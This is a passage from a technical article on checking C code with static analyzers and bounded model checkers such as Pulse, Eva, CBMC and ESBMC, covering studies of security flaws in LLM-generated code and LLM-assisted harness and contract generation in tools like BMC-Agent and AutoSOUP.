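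In ordinary Hoare logic, {P} c {Q} means that if code c starts in a state that satisfies P and finishes, its end state satisfies Q. Q may include states that never occur. *Patch Space Exploration using Static Analysis Feedback* (2023) sets out Pulse's logic, in which the corresponding statement, [P] c [Q], means that c can reach every state in Q from some state in P. This Q may leave out states that do occur, but it cannot include impossible ones. The repaired `decode` cannot reach a state where `n` = 2^32 − 1 and `len` = 4, so only the Hoare-logic Q could include that state.

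Pulse also does not immediately report every fault it finds. In an example from Infer's documentation, a function writes through a null pointer only if its argument `n` is positive. Pulse treats this as a *latent* issue and reports nothing until it finds a caller that passes 1. It makes optimistic assumptions about functions whose code it does not have, which avoids false alarms but can hide real faults.

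This choice matters for helper functions like those that Sun and colleagues found, which are safe only because of how their current callers use them. A sound analyzer that starts at such a helper raises an alarm, while a tool that reports a fault only when a caller makes it certain reports nothing. The alarm is more useful if a person or a coding agent may later add another caller.

The guarantee that every reported bug is real is weaker in the tools than in the theory. The slides *Incorrectness Logic for Scalable Bug Detection* state a theorem that every bug the method identifies is a true bug, but put an asterisk after "no false positives" for Pulse-X, a research tool built on the same ideas. For RacerD, Infer's detector of unsynchronised access from several threads, *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) proves a similar result only under certain assumptions, and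 notes that false alarms can be constructed artificially. Even so, Le, Raad and colleagues report that Pulse-X found 15 new, confirmed bugs in OpenSSL, a heavily reviewed cryptography library.

Infer also suits code that changes often. It analyses each procedure independently, so after a patch it can reuse its results for unchanged code, as Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* explains.

### What analyzers have found in generated code

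The published measurements come almost entirely from heuristic tools. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) uses 84 prompts for C and C++ programs, based on examples in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. One prompt is for a program that stores a password in a buffer and then clears the buffer, a step that compilers sometimes delete. Ten language models answered each prompt twice, once as a "helpful assistant" and once with an instruction that stressed security. The models, now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and eight open-weight models with 3 to 22 billion parameters.

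The researchers ran three analyzers on the resulting 1,646 files. The table adds up their counts across all the language models and both instructions.

| Analyzer | CWE categories found | Most frequent category |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 38 | Unchecked return values, 422 warnings |
| Snyk Code | 13 | Heap buffer overflow, 61 warnings |
| CodeShield | 3 | Access outside a memory buffer, 122 warnings |

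The unchecked `malloc` in `decode` is an example of the most common kind of weakness. Adding up the warnings across categories would be misleading, because the study probably counted some warnings under several categories. CodeQL's counts for unchecked and incorrectly checked return values are almost identical for every language model, and so are its counts for three kinds of buffer error.

CodeQL flagged 187 of 836 files written under the plain instruction and 181 of 810 written under the security instruction, or 22% in both cases. So telling these language models to write secure code made no visible difference overall. The true share of faulty files could be higher, because CodeQL could not analyse files that did not compile, and these count in the total as if they had no faults. It could also be lower, because some warnings may be false and the prompts deliberately describe situations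 in which weaknesses are common.

No CWE category appeared in the results of all three analyzers, and only six of the 48 categories in their combined tables appeared for two. (Shahid and colleagues count five, apparently because one tool writes CWE-23 and another CWE-023.) The results differ partly because the tools use different labels for overlapping categories, such as "heap buffer overflow" and "access outside a memory buffer". But the analyzers also differed on whether files had flaws at all. Snyk Code found nothing in the 161 files that Gemini wrote, while CodeQL flagged 51 of them.

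Other studies with CodeQL give a similar range. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) combined CodeQL with KLEE, which searches for failing inputs by running a program on symbolic values. On 5,000 C tasks chosen to exercise weaknesses common in embedded software, 49% of the programs from CodeLlama 7B and 35% of those from DeepSeek Coder 1.3B had security defects before any repair. Both are also small, old language models. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) examined 7,696 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files that people had published on GitHub and credited to AI tools. CodeQL reported at least one issue in 46.4% of the files, but this figure is not a vulnerability rate because it includes code quality issues such as unused variables.

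Studies that run a sound static analyzer on generated code appear to be very rare. The closest is *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026), which ran the analyzer Eva on 355 C files, but it studies annotations written by language models, not faults in generated code. Eva completed its analysis on only 145 files, or 40.8%. On those, it covered a median of 81% of the statements and raised 0.29 alarms per file. The results list zero alarms for the other 210 files because the analysis failed on them. A larger study would need to separate such failures from clean results and count the work of writing entry points and library specifications.

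### From the first scan to the last alarm

It makes sense to start with the tools that need the least preparation. Semgrep and Cppcheck can scan every patch as it arrives, and CodeQL, Infer or the Clang Static Analyzer can follow once the code builds. A developer should fix what they find before turning to a sound analyzer, which is worth the effort mainly for code that handles untrusted input in C, such as `decode`. For the entry point above and a 32-bit machine, the command is:

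```
frama-c -eva -main check_decode -machdep x86_32 -eva-precision 3 decode.c
```

Before reading the alarms, the reviewer should check in the log that Eva had code or a specification for every function it encountered, and that the analysis reached the statements of interest. Raising the precision setting or unrolling a few loops can then remove many false alarms before anyone reviews them.

Eva's manual demonstrates the analysis on the reference code for Skein, a cryptographic hash function. The first run produced several alarms about uninitialised memory, and unrolling one four-pass loop removed three of them. One alarm remained at precision level 3, and raising the precision further did not remove it. Eva's computed values showed that the program had set only the first byte of an eight-byte result. The fault was in the test program, which requested a hash of 8 bits instead of 8 bytes.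 The program had already compiled, run and printed eight plausible numbers. After the fix, Eva raised no alarms, and a further run with unknown message contents covered every 80-byte message.

A person must decide what to do about any alarm that remains after this treatment. If a real input can trigger it, the code is wrong. If the analysis has lost a relation between variables, as in the repaired `decode`, a split or another domain may help. If the alarm depends on a call the program never makes, the developer can write down what callers must ensure, and that statement needs checking too.

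Language models can help sort the alarms, but they should not dismiss them unsupervised. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which models inspected thousands of static warnings with 81% precision and 95% recall. At that recall, they would miss about one real fault in twenty, so a sound analyzer's guarantee would no longer hold.

When two heuristic tools disagree, a warning from either is worth checking, since the tools search for different things. Taking a vote among the tools would have discarded most of the categories in LLM-CSEC. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL covered only some of the 25 weaknesses it set out to study. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) supplemented CodeQL with Semgrep, a custom script and manual inspection of every snippet.

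It is normal for Eva to raise an alarm that the heuristic tools do not, and this is little help in judging whether the alarm is real. When a heuristic tool gives a warning and Eva does not, the warning may still be real, because Eva may not have reached the line, its settings may describe another machine, or the warning may concern something Eva does not check, such as a file path that an attacker controls. If none of these applies, the warning is false for the calls that Eva analysed. If an alarm remains unclear, a bounded model checker can search for a concrete message that triggers it.

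## Bounded model checking of a C program

A bounded model checker can turn an unclear alarm into a concrete failing input if the fault appears within the unwinding bound. Two open-source tools do this for C. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, report that thousands of developers have used the older one, the C Bounded Model Checker (CBMC), on code that includes the Linux kernel. The other, ESBMC, began as a fork of a 2008 version of CBMC. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) describes how the fork originally kept CBMC's front end but passed the resulting formulas to SMT solvers.

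### From C code to a formula

Both tools need an entry point. This harness lets CBMC call `decode` with every message up to a chosen length:

```c
void check_decode(void) {
    size_t len;
    __CPROVER_assume(len <= MAX_LEN);
    uint8_t *buf = malloc(len);
    __CPROVER_assume(buf != NULL);
    decode(buf, len);
}
```

CBMC lets a variable without an initial value, such as `len`, take any value, and it treats the bytes of the new block the same way. The first assumption discards messages that are too long, and the second discards executions in which the harness's own allocation fails. The block has exactly `len` bytes, so any read past the message is also a read past the block. The command for messages of up to 8 bytes is:

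```
cbmc decode.c --function check_decode -D MAX_LEN=8 --unwind 3 --trace
```

CBMC then works through these steps.

1. It parses the code, determines the width of every value, and turns loops and branches into conditional jumps.
2. It inserts an assertion before each risky operation. Before `p[0]`, for example, it asserts that `p` points inside a live block of memory.
3. It unrolls each loop into copies of the body, each inside its own `if`.
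4. It gives a variable a new name at every assignment. In this *static single assignment* (SSA) form, each name has one value, so assignments become equations.
5. It joins the equations to the negated assertions and passes the result to a solver.
6. If the solver finds a solution, CBMC translates it back into a list of assignments in the original program.

The equations for the first two passes of the loop in `decode` are roughly as follows, where b0 to b3 are the first four bytes of the message.

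```
g1 ⇔ len ≥ 4
n1 = b0 | b1 << 8 | b2 << 16 | b3 << 24
i1 = 0
g2 ⇔ g1 ∧ i1 < n1          the first pass runs
i2 = i1 + 1
g3 ⇔ g2 ∧ i2 < n1          the second pass runs
```

The inserted checks on the reads amount to g2 ⇒ 4·i1 + 7 < len for the first pass and g3 ⇒ 4·i2 + 7 < len for the second. *Kani* (2026), a paper on a Rust checker built on CBMC, gives the general formula. For a program P_k with its loops unrolled to bound k, it is

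ψ_k = SSA(P_k) ∧ (¬φ_1 ∨ ¬φ_2 ∨ … ∨ ¬φ_m)

where SSA(P_k) joins all equations of the form g_j → (x_j = e_j), and φ_1 to φ_m are the assertions. This is the formula E ∧ ¬P from the first section, with the executions written out as equations.

By default, CBMC translates ψ_k into a formula over single bits and uses a SAT solver, which handles only true and false. According to Cordeiro's lecture on ESBMC, *Exploring Automated Software Testing, Verification, and Repair Strategies*, adding two w-bit numbers adds w variables and 6w clauses to the formula, or 192 clauses for a 32-bit addition. Multiplication and division need far more. ESBMC's SMT solvers can reason about arrays and fixed-width integers more directly. The fixed width matters because a solver that treated `n` as an ordinary mathematical integer would compute 4 × 2^30 = 2^32 without wrapping and miss the size wrap in `decode`.

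### What the solver finds in decode

One solution is `len` = 4 with the bytes `01 00 00 00`. Then `n` is 1, so the first pass runs, but it needs bytes 4 to 7 of a message that ends at byte 3. The trace lists these values in order and ends at `p[0]` in `read_u32`, where the pointer is one byte past the last valid byte. The solver could return another solution, such as a 7-byte message, and the option `--beautify` makes CBMC look for a simpler one. Whichever solution it returns, the reviewer can use the message in a regression test.

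CBMC decides each assertion separately, so a single run can expose several faults. The table shows what each of the four requires.

| Fault in `decode` | Options that expose it | Example of a violation | On by default in CBMC 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing length check | `--pointer-check` | `len` = 4 and a count of 1 | Yes |
| Unchecked `malloc` | `--pointer-check`, `--malloc-may-fail`, `--malloc-fail-null` | Any count above 0, with a null result from `malloc` | Yes |
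| Size wrap | `--pointer-check`, `--32` | 8 bytes that start `00 00 00 40`, a count of 2^30 | Only the pointer check; CBMC assumes the word size of the machine it runs on |
| Sign-bit shift | `--signed-overflow-check` | A fourth byte of 128 or more | Yes |

The option `--undefined-shift-check` does not catch the last fault, despite its name. The examples in *Property checking*, part of Model Checking's training pages for CBMC, show it checking for shift distances that are negative or too large and for negative operands. Here the distance is 24 and the operand is positive, and CBMC treats the oversized result as an overflow.

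On a 32-bit machine, `--unsigned-overflow-check` would also flag the multiplication that makes the size wrap. The check is off by default, which makes sense because much correct code relies on unsigned wrapping.

Debian's *cbmc* manual page lists the checks that CBMC has applied by default since version 6.0. Older versions can easily report success without checking anything. Kroening and colleagues ran version 5.12 on a function that computes an absolute value, and CBMC reported success after generating no conditions to check. With the signed overflow check on, it found in about 4 milliseconds that the function fails for −2,147,483,648, whose negation does not fit in 32 bits. In a study of 2,005 verification tasks in 24 open-source projects, Kolyakov and colleagues found that FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, still used version 5.95.1. The option `--show-properties` prints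 what CBMC will check, and a reviewer should read that list before trusting a pass.

Adding the length check from the first section, which rejects `n > (len - 4) / 4`, limits `n` to at most 1 for messages of up to 8 bytes. On a rerun, every check on the reads passes, but CBMC still reports the null pointer and the shift. After a null check and a cast to `uint32_t` are added, it should report success for all messages of up to 8 bytes, of which there are more than 10^19.

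The same harness also catches the plausible but wrong repair from the first section, `n * sizeof(uint32_t) > len - 4`. This version passes on a 64-bit machine, but with `--32` CBMC finds that the count 2^30 gets past the check. CBMC's `malloc` returns a valid pointer to a zero-size object when 0 bytes are requested, as the CProver manual's *memory-primitives* page explains, so the first write to `out` violates the pointer check.

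### When the bound is too low

Eight bytes leave room for only one word, so it is worth raising `MAX_LEN` to 64. The count can then be as high as 15, and the loop can run 15 times. CBMC cannot work out this limit from the code because it depends on the message, so someone has to choose the bound. Model Checking's *What is loop unwinding?* describes the common mistake of setting `--unwind` to the number of passes. The option counts tests of the loop condition, and there is one more test than there are passes, so 15 passes need a bound of 16.

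Suppose a developer guesses 8, which covers executions with up to seven passes. After unrolling the loop, CBMC adds an *unwinding assertion*, which states that no execution needs to go further. This assertion fails, for instance on a 36-byte message with a count of 8:

```
unwinding assertion loop 0: FAILURE
```

The assertion fails because the bound is too low, not because `decode` is faulty. With `--unwind 16` it passes, and the result then covers every message of up to 64 bytes, because the check includes every execution that the harness allows.

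Without the unwinding assertion, CBMC assumes that the loop has ended when it reaches the bound. It discards every longer execution, including any code that would have run after the loop. If a language model replaced the call to `malloc` with a fixed array, `static uint32_t out[12]`, a 56-byte message with a count of 13 would write past the array on the thirteenth pass. CBMC would still report success with `--unwind 8 --no-unwinding-assertions`. Turning the assertion on would make the same run fail, and raising the bound to 16 would reveal the bad write.

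The option `--partial-loops` lets an execution leave a loop early and carry on as if the loop had finished. According to the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, this can expose faults in later code even with a small bound, but the resulting trace may be impossible in the real program.

Most developers avoid the silent failure. Kolyakov and colleagues found that all 24 projects used unwinding assertions, and only two tasks failed because of them alone. About 54% of the tasks set an explicit bound. The median of the tasks' largest bounds was 2, which allows a single pass through a loop, and the highest was 1,515. Bounds this small can pass the unwinding assertions only because the harness or the program keeps loops short. The assertions can't show whether that restriction is realistic. If `MAX_LEN` is 64, the check will miss a fault that needs a 1,000-byte message, however high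 the bound is.

### Dropping the bound with k-induction

ESBMC can sometimes prove a property for any number of passes by *k-induction*, which extends ordinary mathematical induction. Let s_0, s_1 and so on be the program's states at successive passes of a loop. I(s) means that the loop can start in state s, T(s, s′) that one pass leads from s to s′, and P(s) that the property holds in s. The base case looks for a violation in the first k states:

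I(s_0) ∧ T(s_0, s_1) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−2}, s_{k−1}) ∧ (¬P(s_0) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(s_{k−1}))

The inductive step drops the requirement that the loop has just started. It looks for k good states in a row followed by a bad one:

P(s_0) ∧ … ∧ P(s_{k−1}) ∧ T(s_0, s_1) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬P(s_k)

If neither formula has a solution, the property holds on every pass. A solution to the base case is a real counterexample. A solution to the step may start from a state that the program never reaches, so ESBMC raises k and repeats the checks. It also checks a *forward condition*, which holds if no execution goes beyond k passes. If it holds, the base case has already covered every execution.

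Cordeiro's example is a loop that counts an arbitrary unsigned number `x` down to 0. Unrolling it could take more than four billion copies of the loop body. The inductive step is very simple because the loop ends only when `x` is no longer above 0, and an unsigned number can't be negative, so `x` must be 0.

The repaired `decode` should be nearly as easy. For the inductive step, ESBMC gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, here only `i`, but `n` still satisfies the length check. That check and the loop condition i < n together imply 4i + 7 < len, as in the previous section. So k = 1 is enough to prove the reads safe for messages of any length.

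A small change to the loop breaks this proof. A language model could just as well have written:

```c
size_t pos = 4;
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    out[i] = read_u32(buf + pos);
    pos += 4;
}
```

This code is also correct, but the loop now changes `pos` as well, so the step can start with any combination of `i` and `pos`. For k = 1, the solver can choose a 12-byte message with `n` = 2, `i` = 0 and `pos` = 8. The first read covers bytes 8 to 11, which is within bounds, and the second goes past the end. No real execution has `pos` = 8 when `i` is 0, but the formula does not rule this out. A larger k does not help, because a message of 4k + 8 bytes with a count of k + 1 and the same starting values gives k reads within bounds and then one out of bounds.

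The missing fact is the loop invariant pos = 4 + 4i. If a developer adds it as an assertion at the top of the loop, it becomes part of P, and k = 1 works again. ESBMC can infer some invariants, but Cordeiro describes these as intervals for single variables, which cannot link `pos` to `i`. Someone therefore usually has to supply this kind of invariant. ESBMC's documentation lists a 2024 paper by Pirzada and colleagues on getting invariants from a language model instead. Without such an invariant, ESBMC keeps raising k until it reaches its limit and returns no verdict.

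### Where bounded model checking struggles

The formula grows with every copy of a loop body, and nested loops multiply the copies. Even so, about 95% of the tasks that Kolyakov and colleagues ran finished within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and the median CBMC task spent 0.40 seconds building and solving the formula. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method performs, since developers chose the targets and presumably dropped many tasks that never finished. Of the 57 tasks that did not complete even with higher limits, 54 ran out of time or memory. The causes included unbounded loops, recursion and buffers of unknown size, as in the harness for `decode`. The amount of code is a poor predictor of running time, because tasks that covered similar numbers of lines differed by up to four orders of magnitude.

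Calls through function pointers also enlarge the formula. CBMC replaces each one with conditional calls to every function whose type matches. In a program with many handlers of the same type, the formula therefore includes handlers that could never run at that point.

CBMC includes its own definitions of common C library functions, such as those for memory allocation and strings. For other missing code, someone has to write an environment model. CBMC's memory model also has gaps. It never reuses the address of a freed block, so it will "prove" that a new block always has a different address from a freed one, even though real machines can reuse addresses.

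Kroening and colleagues count floating-point arithmetic among CBMC's strengths because CBMC models it bit by bit. The resulting circuits are large, so long calculations can be slow to check. The checks for infinite and NaN results are off by default, so checking code that divides or multiplies measurements requires `--float-overflow-check` and `--nan-check`.

When a program has threads, the checker must consider the order in which they run as well as their inputs. In one of Cordeiro's examples, a thread sets `val1` to 1 and later sets `val2` to `val1 + 1`, using a separate lock for each variable. A second thread reads both and asserts that the second value is one more than the first. The assertion holds in the first order that ESBMC tries, but fails when the second thread runs between the two updates and reads 1 and 0. Ignoring locks, two threads with six and ten steps can interleave in 8,008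 ways, so ESBMC can limit the number of switches between threads to reduce the orders it checks. CBMC instead encodes the possible orders of reads and writes in a single formula. By default, it assumes that every thread sees writes immediately, which many processors do not guarantee.

### Large C projects and the current ESBMC

To check a large project with CBMC, developers first build it with CBMC's `goto-cc`, which replaces the compiler in the project's build system and produces a version of the program for analysis. Checking everything from `main` is rarely feasible, so developers check selected functions. Kolyakov and colleagues found that the share of functions these checks cover falls sharply as projects grow. The projects had between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the checks in any one project reached code in at most 264 functions.

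*Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Large C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2026) presents a method for choosing which functions to check. It preprocesses the source automatically, ranks functions from most to least critical, and guides the checker through the code. The method used little memory and found vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects, whose developers confirmed them. This seems a sensible way to use limited resources, but functions ranked low may still go unchecked.

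ESBMC now accepts C++, Python, Rust, Kotlin and Solidity as well as C, and has a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code with commands to verify and audit code. A related project, ESBMC-AI, gives counterexamples to a language model so that it can repair the code. ESBMC's defaults differ from CBMC's. It checks pointers, array bounds, division by zero and assertions by default, but users have to request overflow checks, so a default run could miss the sign-bit shift in `decode`.

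The Python front end works on code with type annotations. It parses the program, infers the remaining types and translates the result into the same intermediate form that ESBMC uses for C. ESBMC can then check for division by zero, bad indices, overflow and failed assertions. Overflow reports need some care because Python integers grow as needed instead of overflowing.

ESBMC can raise false alarms on Python code, as an example in its documentation shows. A function divides 42 by `x` if `cond` is false. The program annotates both variables as `int` but fills them from `random()`, which returns a fraction between 0 and 1. ESBMC reports a division by zero with values of about 2.6 × 10^−10 for `cond` and 3.5 × 10^−77 for `x`, apparently because it follows the annotations and rounds both to 0. Python ignores annotations at run time, so it would treat that `cond` as true and never reach the division.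 The error could occur only if both calls returned exactly 0. A reviewer should therefore run a type checker first and replay any Python counterexample in the Python interpreter.

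## Writing harnesses and environment models with language models

The harness for `decode` in the previous section was short because `decode` takes plain bytes and calls very little other code. Most functions in a real program take pointers to structures that other code has filled in, and they call drivers or network code that the checker cannot follow. Unless someone specifies which values the inputs may have and what these calls may return, the checker has to allow every combination, including those that never occur.

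Writing harnesses by hand is slow. For *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) wrote harnesses for 73 functions in four operating systems for small devices. They timed 21 of the harnesses, and the median took 72 minutes. When the researchers put 89 known memory faults back into the code, the harnesses exposed 66 of them, and 8 more after someone raised a bound or included another file. The harnesses also exposed 19 new faults. But at the median pace, one person would need more than four months to cover 600 functions, so several groups now have language models write the harnesses.

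### Assumptions that are too loose or too tight

This harness checks `read_u32` alone, with the missing cast added:

```c
void check_read_u32(void) {
    size_t size;
    uint8_t *p = malloc(size);
    __CPROVER_assume(p != NULL);
    read_u32(p);
}
```

The harness assumes only that `p` is not null. CBMC reports a read outside the block, for example at `p[1]` when `size` is 1. If every caller passes at least four bytes, this is a false alarm. Adding `__CPROVER_assume(size >= 4);` removes it, and CBMC then reports no errors in the function for any values of the four bytes.

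That pass is useful only if callers really do supply four readable bytes. The repaired `decode` does, but the original does not. The new assumption makes the missing length check invisible from inside `read_u32`, so someone has to check the assumption wherever the function is called. To do this for `decode`, a developer can replace `read_u32` with a stub:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
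    __CPROVER_assert(__CPROVER_r_ok(p, 4), "four readable bytes");
    uint32_t result;
    return result;
}
```

The expression `__CPROVER_r_ok(p, 4)` is true if the program may read four bytes at `p`. The original `decode` fails this assertion and the repaired one passes. The stub can return any 32-bit number, which is enough for checking memory safety. Checking the decoded words would need a stub whose result depends on the bytes at `p`.

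Some assumptions are wrong however callers handle length. Suppose `read_u32` still lacks its cast, so CBMC reports the shift into the sign bit that occurs when `p[3]` is 128 or more. Adding `__CPROVER_assume(p[3] < 128);` would silence the report, but the fault would remain because the byte comes from the message, which an attacker may control.

Experts make such mistakes too. Amusuo and colleagues found that a FreeRTOS harness for a function that processes TCP packets always set the packet length to an invalid value, so CBMC covered only about 11% of the code. Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 of the 2,005 existing tasks they studied.

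### How BMC-Agent sets up a check

Sun and colleagues built BMC-Agent, which uses a language model to propose contracts and settings and a bounded model checker, usually CBMC, to test them. BMC-Agent prepares each function in four steps.

1. The language model drafts a contract for the function, after it has drafted those of the functions it calls. It reads the body and a limited number of call sites, and gives priority to conditions that the call sites support. A contract based on the body alone could treat a bug as intended behaviour.
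2. The language model chooses the optional checks, the unwinding bounds and a time limit. For example, it turns on overflow checks only where they make sense for the code, because turning on every check everywhere would produce too many irrelevant reports.
3. It decides which called functions CBMC should analyse in full and which it should replace with stubs. A fixed rule always includes small functions from the same file if they have no loops, recursion, memory allocation or calls through function pointers. Each stub may return any value that its contract's postcondition allows.
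4. An ordinary program builds the harness from these choices and runs CBMC.

The result is "verified clean", a counterexample or inconclusive. If CBMC reports success without having checked any conditions, BMC-Agent records the result as inconclusive.

A counterexample at this point may come from a bad assumption, so BMC-Agent puts it through four validation stages.

1. **Callee feasibility.** The counterexample may depend on a value that only a stub could return. BMC-Agent restores the real functions, fixes the inputs to those in the counterexample and runs CBMC again.
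2. **Input reachability.** BMC-Agent gives a caller arbitrary inputs and asserts that it never passes the values in the counterexample. If CBMC refutes this, the caller can pass them, and BMC-Agent repeats the question one level up. It checks each level separately, so the steps may be possible individually but not in one execution.
3. **Dynamic replay.** The language model writes a program that starts at the highest caller and runs down to the fault. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it, and ignores any crash that occurs in the setup code.
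4. **Realism audit.** Fixed rules reject known artefacts of the method. The language model then judges whether the remaining cases could arise in the deployed system, where, for instance, some hardware states are impossible.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the process with a correctly cast `read_u32`. The language model first proposes the precondition `p != NULL`, and CBMC finds the short buffer. The callers check that the message has at least 8 bytes before they read its header, and that it has room for the declared count before they read the words that follow. No call can therefore pass too few bytes if the buffer really has the stated length. The language model then proposes that `p` must address four readable bytes, and the function passes CBMC's check. The new precondition must also be checked at each call.

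### Four conditions for a tighter contract

A precondition that excludes a counterexample will always make it disappear, so its disappearance is not evidence that the new precondition is right. Sun and colleagues therefore define four conditions for accepting a change. Let P be the current precondition, Δ the added clause and σ₀ the state in which the rejected counterexample enters the function.

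| Condition | What it requires | What BMC-Agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | σ₀ does not satisfy P ∧ Δ | Ensures this by the way it builds the clause |
| Satisfiable | At least one state satisfies P ∧ Δ | Inserts an assertion that always fails and confirms that CBMC can reach it |
| Non-deleting | Every other counterexample satisfies P ∧ Δ or has itself failed validation | Leaves this unchecked |
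| Justified | No observed caller enters the function in a state that violates Δ | Asserts Δ at the observed call sites and runs the solver |

BMC-Agent can also tighten a stub's postcondition. This change is justified if the real function never returns a value that the new clause excludes.

The clause `p[3] < 128` is effective and satisfiable but not justified, because `decode` passes on whatever bytes the message contains. The requirement of four readable bytes is justified for the repaired `decode` but not for the original, where the counterexample shows a real bug.

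Justification is the most important of the four conditions. Sun and colleagues prove that justification is enough to preserve every counterexample that an observed caller and the real called functions can produce. The third condition is harder to enforce because CBMC does not list every counterexample, so BMC-Agent has no complete set to compare against.

The main weakness is that BMC-Agent justifies an inferred precondition only against the callers it has analyzed. `read_u32` is visible outside its file, so another program could call it with two bytes. A team that relies on an inferred precondition should therefore keep it in the source and check it again whenever a new call is added.

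### Results on VibeOS

VibeOS is a useful test because a language model wrote so much of it. *VibeOS, an aarch64 Operating System built completely in Claude Code* describes a system that boots on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, browses the web and runs the game Doom. The developer built it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and asked Google's Gemini for help with bugs that spanned many files.

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 VibeOS functions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Of the 600 harnesses, 546 compiled at the first attempt, and the agent repaired 53 of the other 54. CBMC produced 3,670 counterexample records, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups by function and property type. The first validation stages left 161 groups for the realism audit, and 43 candidates reached the final report. The researchers read the source and confirmed 21 bugs in 13 functions. In one bug, the program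 loader can write an address past the end of the memory it has mapped.

The total running time was 14.1 hours, or about 85 seconds per function. The language model cost about 15 cents per function, or a little over $4 per confirmed bug. These costs are extrapolated, since the logs recorded usage for only 43% of the agent's calls, and they leave out the time people spent reviewing the candidates.

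For comparison, Sun and colleagues ran FM-Agent, a system that relies on a language model for the reasoning as well. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, describe how it writes contracts in plain English, starting with the program's entry points and working down. Each caller i expects some precondition P_i and postcondition Q_i of the function it calls. In principle, the function's contract combines them as

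P = P_1 ∨ … ∨ P_n, Q = Q_1 ∧ … ∧ Q_n

so the function must accept the inputs of every caller and satisfy all of their expectations. The language model then works through the body in small blocks, writing down what holds after each one. FM-Agent reports a possible bug if the final statement does not imply the postcondition.

This reasoning is not sound, so a lack of reports does not prove that the code is free of faults. But it can find faults for which nobody has written a formal property. In VibeOS, Ding and colleagues found that the function `net_ping` fails immediately if its timeout is below 10 milliseconds, because an integer division rounds the number of loop passes down to zero. The division is well defined in C, so CBMC's built-in checks would not flag it.

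| Result on VibeOS | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 43 | 120 |
| Confirmed bugs | 21 (49%) | 20 (17%) |
| Functions with confirmed bugs | 13 | 20 |
| Arithmetic and range errors | 13 | 11 |
| Memory bounds and pointer errors | 7 | 2 |
| Broken interface promises and wrong ordering | 0 | 6 |
| Packet format errors | 1 | 1 |

The 17% probably understates how precise FM-Agent can be. As Ding and colleagues describe it, FM-Agent reports a bug only after a generated test has triggered it, and their own run on the VibeOS kernel found 23 bugs. Sun and colleagues say the released version had no equivalent of their own replay step. They also did the manual review themselves, and nobody knows how many bugs VibeOS contains. Only four functions appear in both lists of confirmed bugs, which suggests that each system missed many bugs.

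The researchers also removed parts of BMC-Agent to see which ones mattered. They used 47 functions that contain 11 of the 21 confirmed bugs.

| Configuration | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26 | 11 |
| Without dynamic replay | 18 | 7 |
| Without the realism audit | 11 | 1 |
| With fixed checks, bounds and stubs | 6 | 2 |

The system with fewer filters reported fewer candidates. The realism audit is a filter, but it also supplies the information that the language model uses to repair contracts, so removing it weakens later checks. The comparison somewhat favours the full system, because it had already found the 11 bugs. The last row may partly reflect the choice of CBMC 5.95.1, an old version that leaves most checks off by default.

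### Linux drivers and the meaning of "verified clean"

BMC-Agent helps most when a program is too large for a single formula. On the 29 Linux driver programs from the first section, CBMC alone reached the known error in 10. BMC-Agent, using CBMC, reached it in those 10 and 8 others. On the smaller tasks from the Amazon library, it matched CBMC's results because it included all the called functions and so gave CBMC essentially the same problem.

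Sun and colleagues then looked for unknown bugs in Linux drivers. They reviewed the reports, wrote patches by hand and proposed 42 fixes. The kernel's maintainers had merged 14 of them by 23 November 2026. This is stronger evidence than the VibeOS review because the maintainers had no part in building the tool. Most of the 14 bugs are in code that handles failures. For example, several drivers turned off a clock or released other resources even though an earlier step in suspending the device had failed. Outside Linux, the researchers confirmed 68 defects in eleven projects, including seven in Claude's C Compiler. The maintainers of jq, a widely used JSON processor, published security advisories for two of them.

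The result for many other functions, including decoders in OpenSSL, was "verified clean". This means that CBMC found no violation of the selected properties within the unwinding bound, under the inferred contract and with the chosen stubs. Such a function may still have bugs, including memory errors that only some callers trigger.

Such a result carries over to a whole program only if every call meets the precondition of the function it calls, every function replaced by a stub satisfies its own contract, and the stub covers everything the function can do. For example, if a real function also writes through a pointer but its stub only returns a number, CBMC will not consider how that write affects the caller.

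### AutoSOUP and embedded code

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less control over its three-stage process. An ordinary program gives the model one small task at a time and tests each answer before using it.

1. **Scope.** AutoSOUP begins with the file that contains the chosen function, sets every loop bound to 1 and adds stubs with almost unrestricted results. It can then bring in the files that define the stubbed functions, provided the check stays within limits on time and memory.
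2. **Loop bounds.** It raises a bound if CBMC has not reached some code with a memory check, or if more passes could cause a violation.
3. **Environment.** For each violation, the language model proposes an assumption that removes it and then examines the callers. If they ensure the assumption, AutoSOUP keeps it in the harness. If a caller can break it and trigger the violation, AutoSOUP reports a bug.

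In RIOT, an operating system for small devices, AutoSOUP found a memory copy that is safe only if a string is short enough. It traced the string back to a public function, `nanocoap_sock_post`, which does not check the length. AutoSOUP therefore reported a write outside the buffer instead of adding an assumption that the string is short enough.

A stub can hide a fault by leaving out a single possible return value. In an example from the paper, a loop writes to a 10-element array and should stop before `n`, which a stub supplies, but the loop condition is `i <= n`. If the stub returns only numbers below 10, every write stays inside the array and the check passes. If it can also return 10, CBMC finds the out-of-bounds write.

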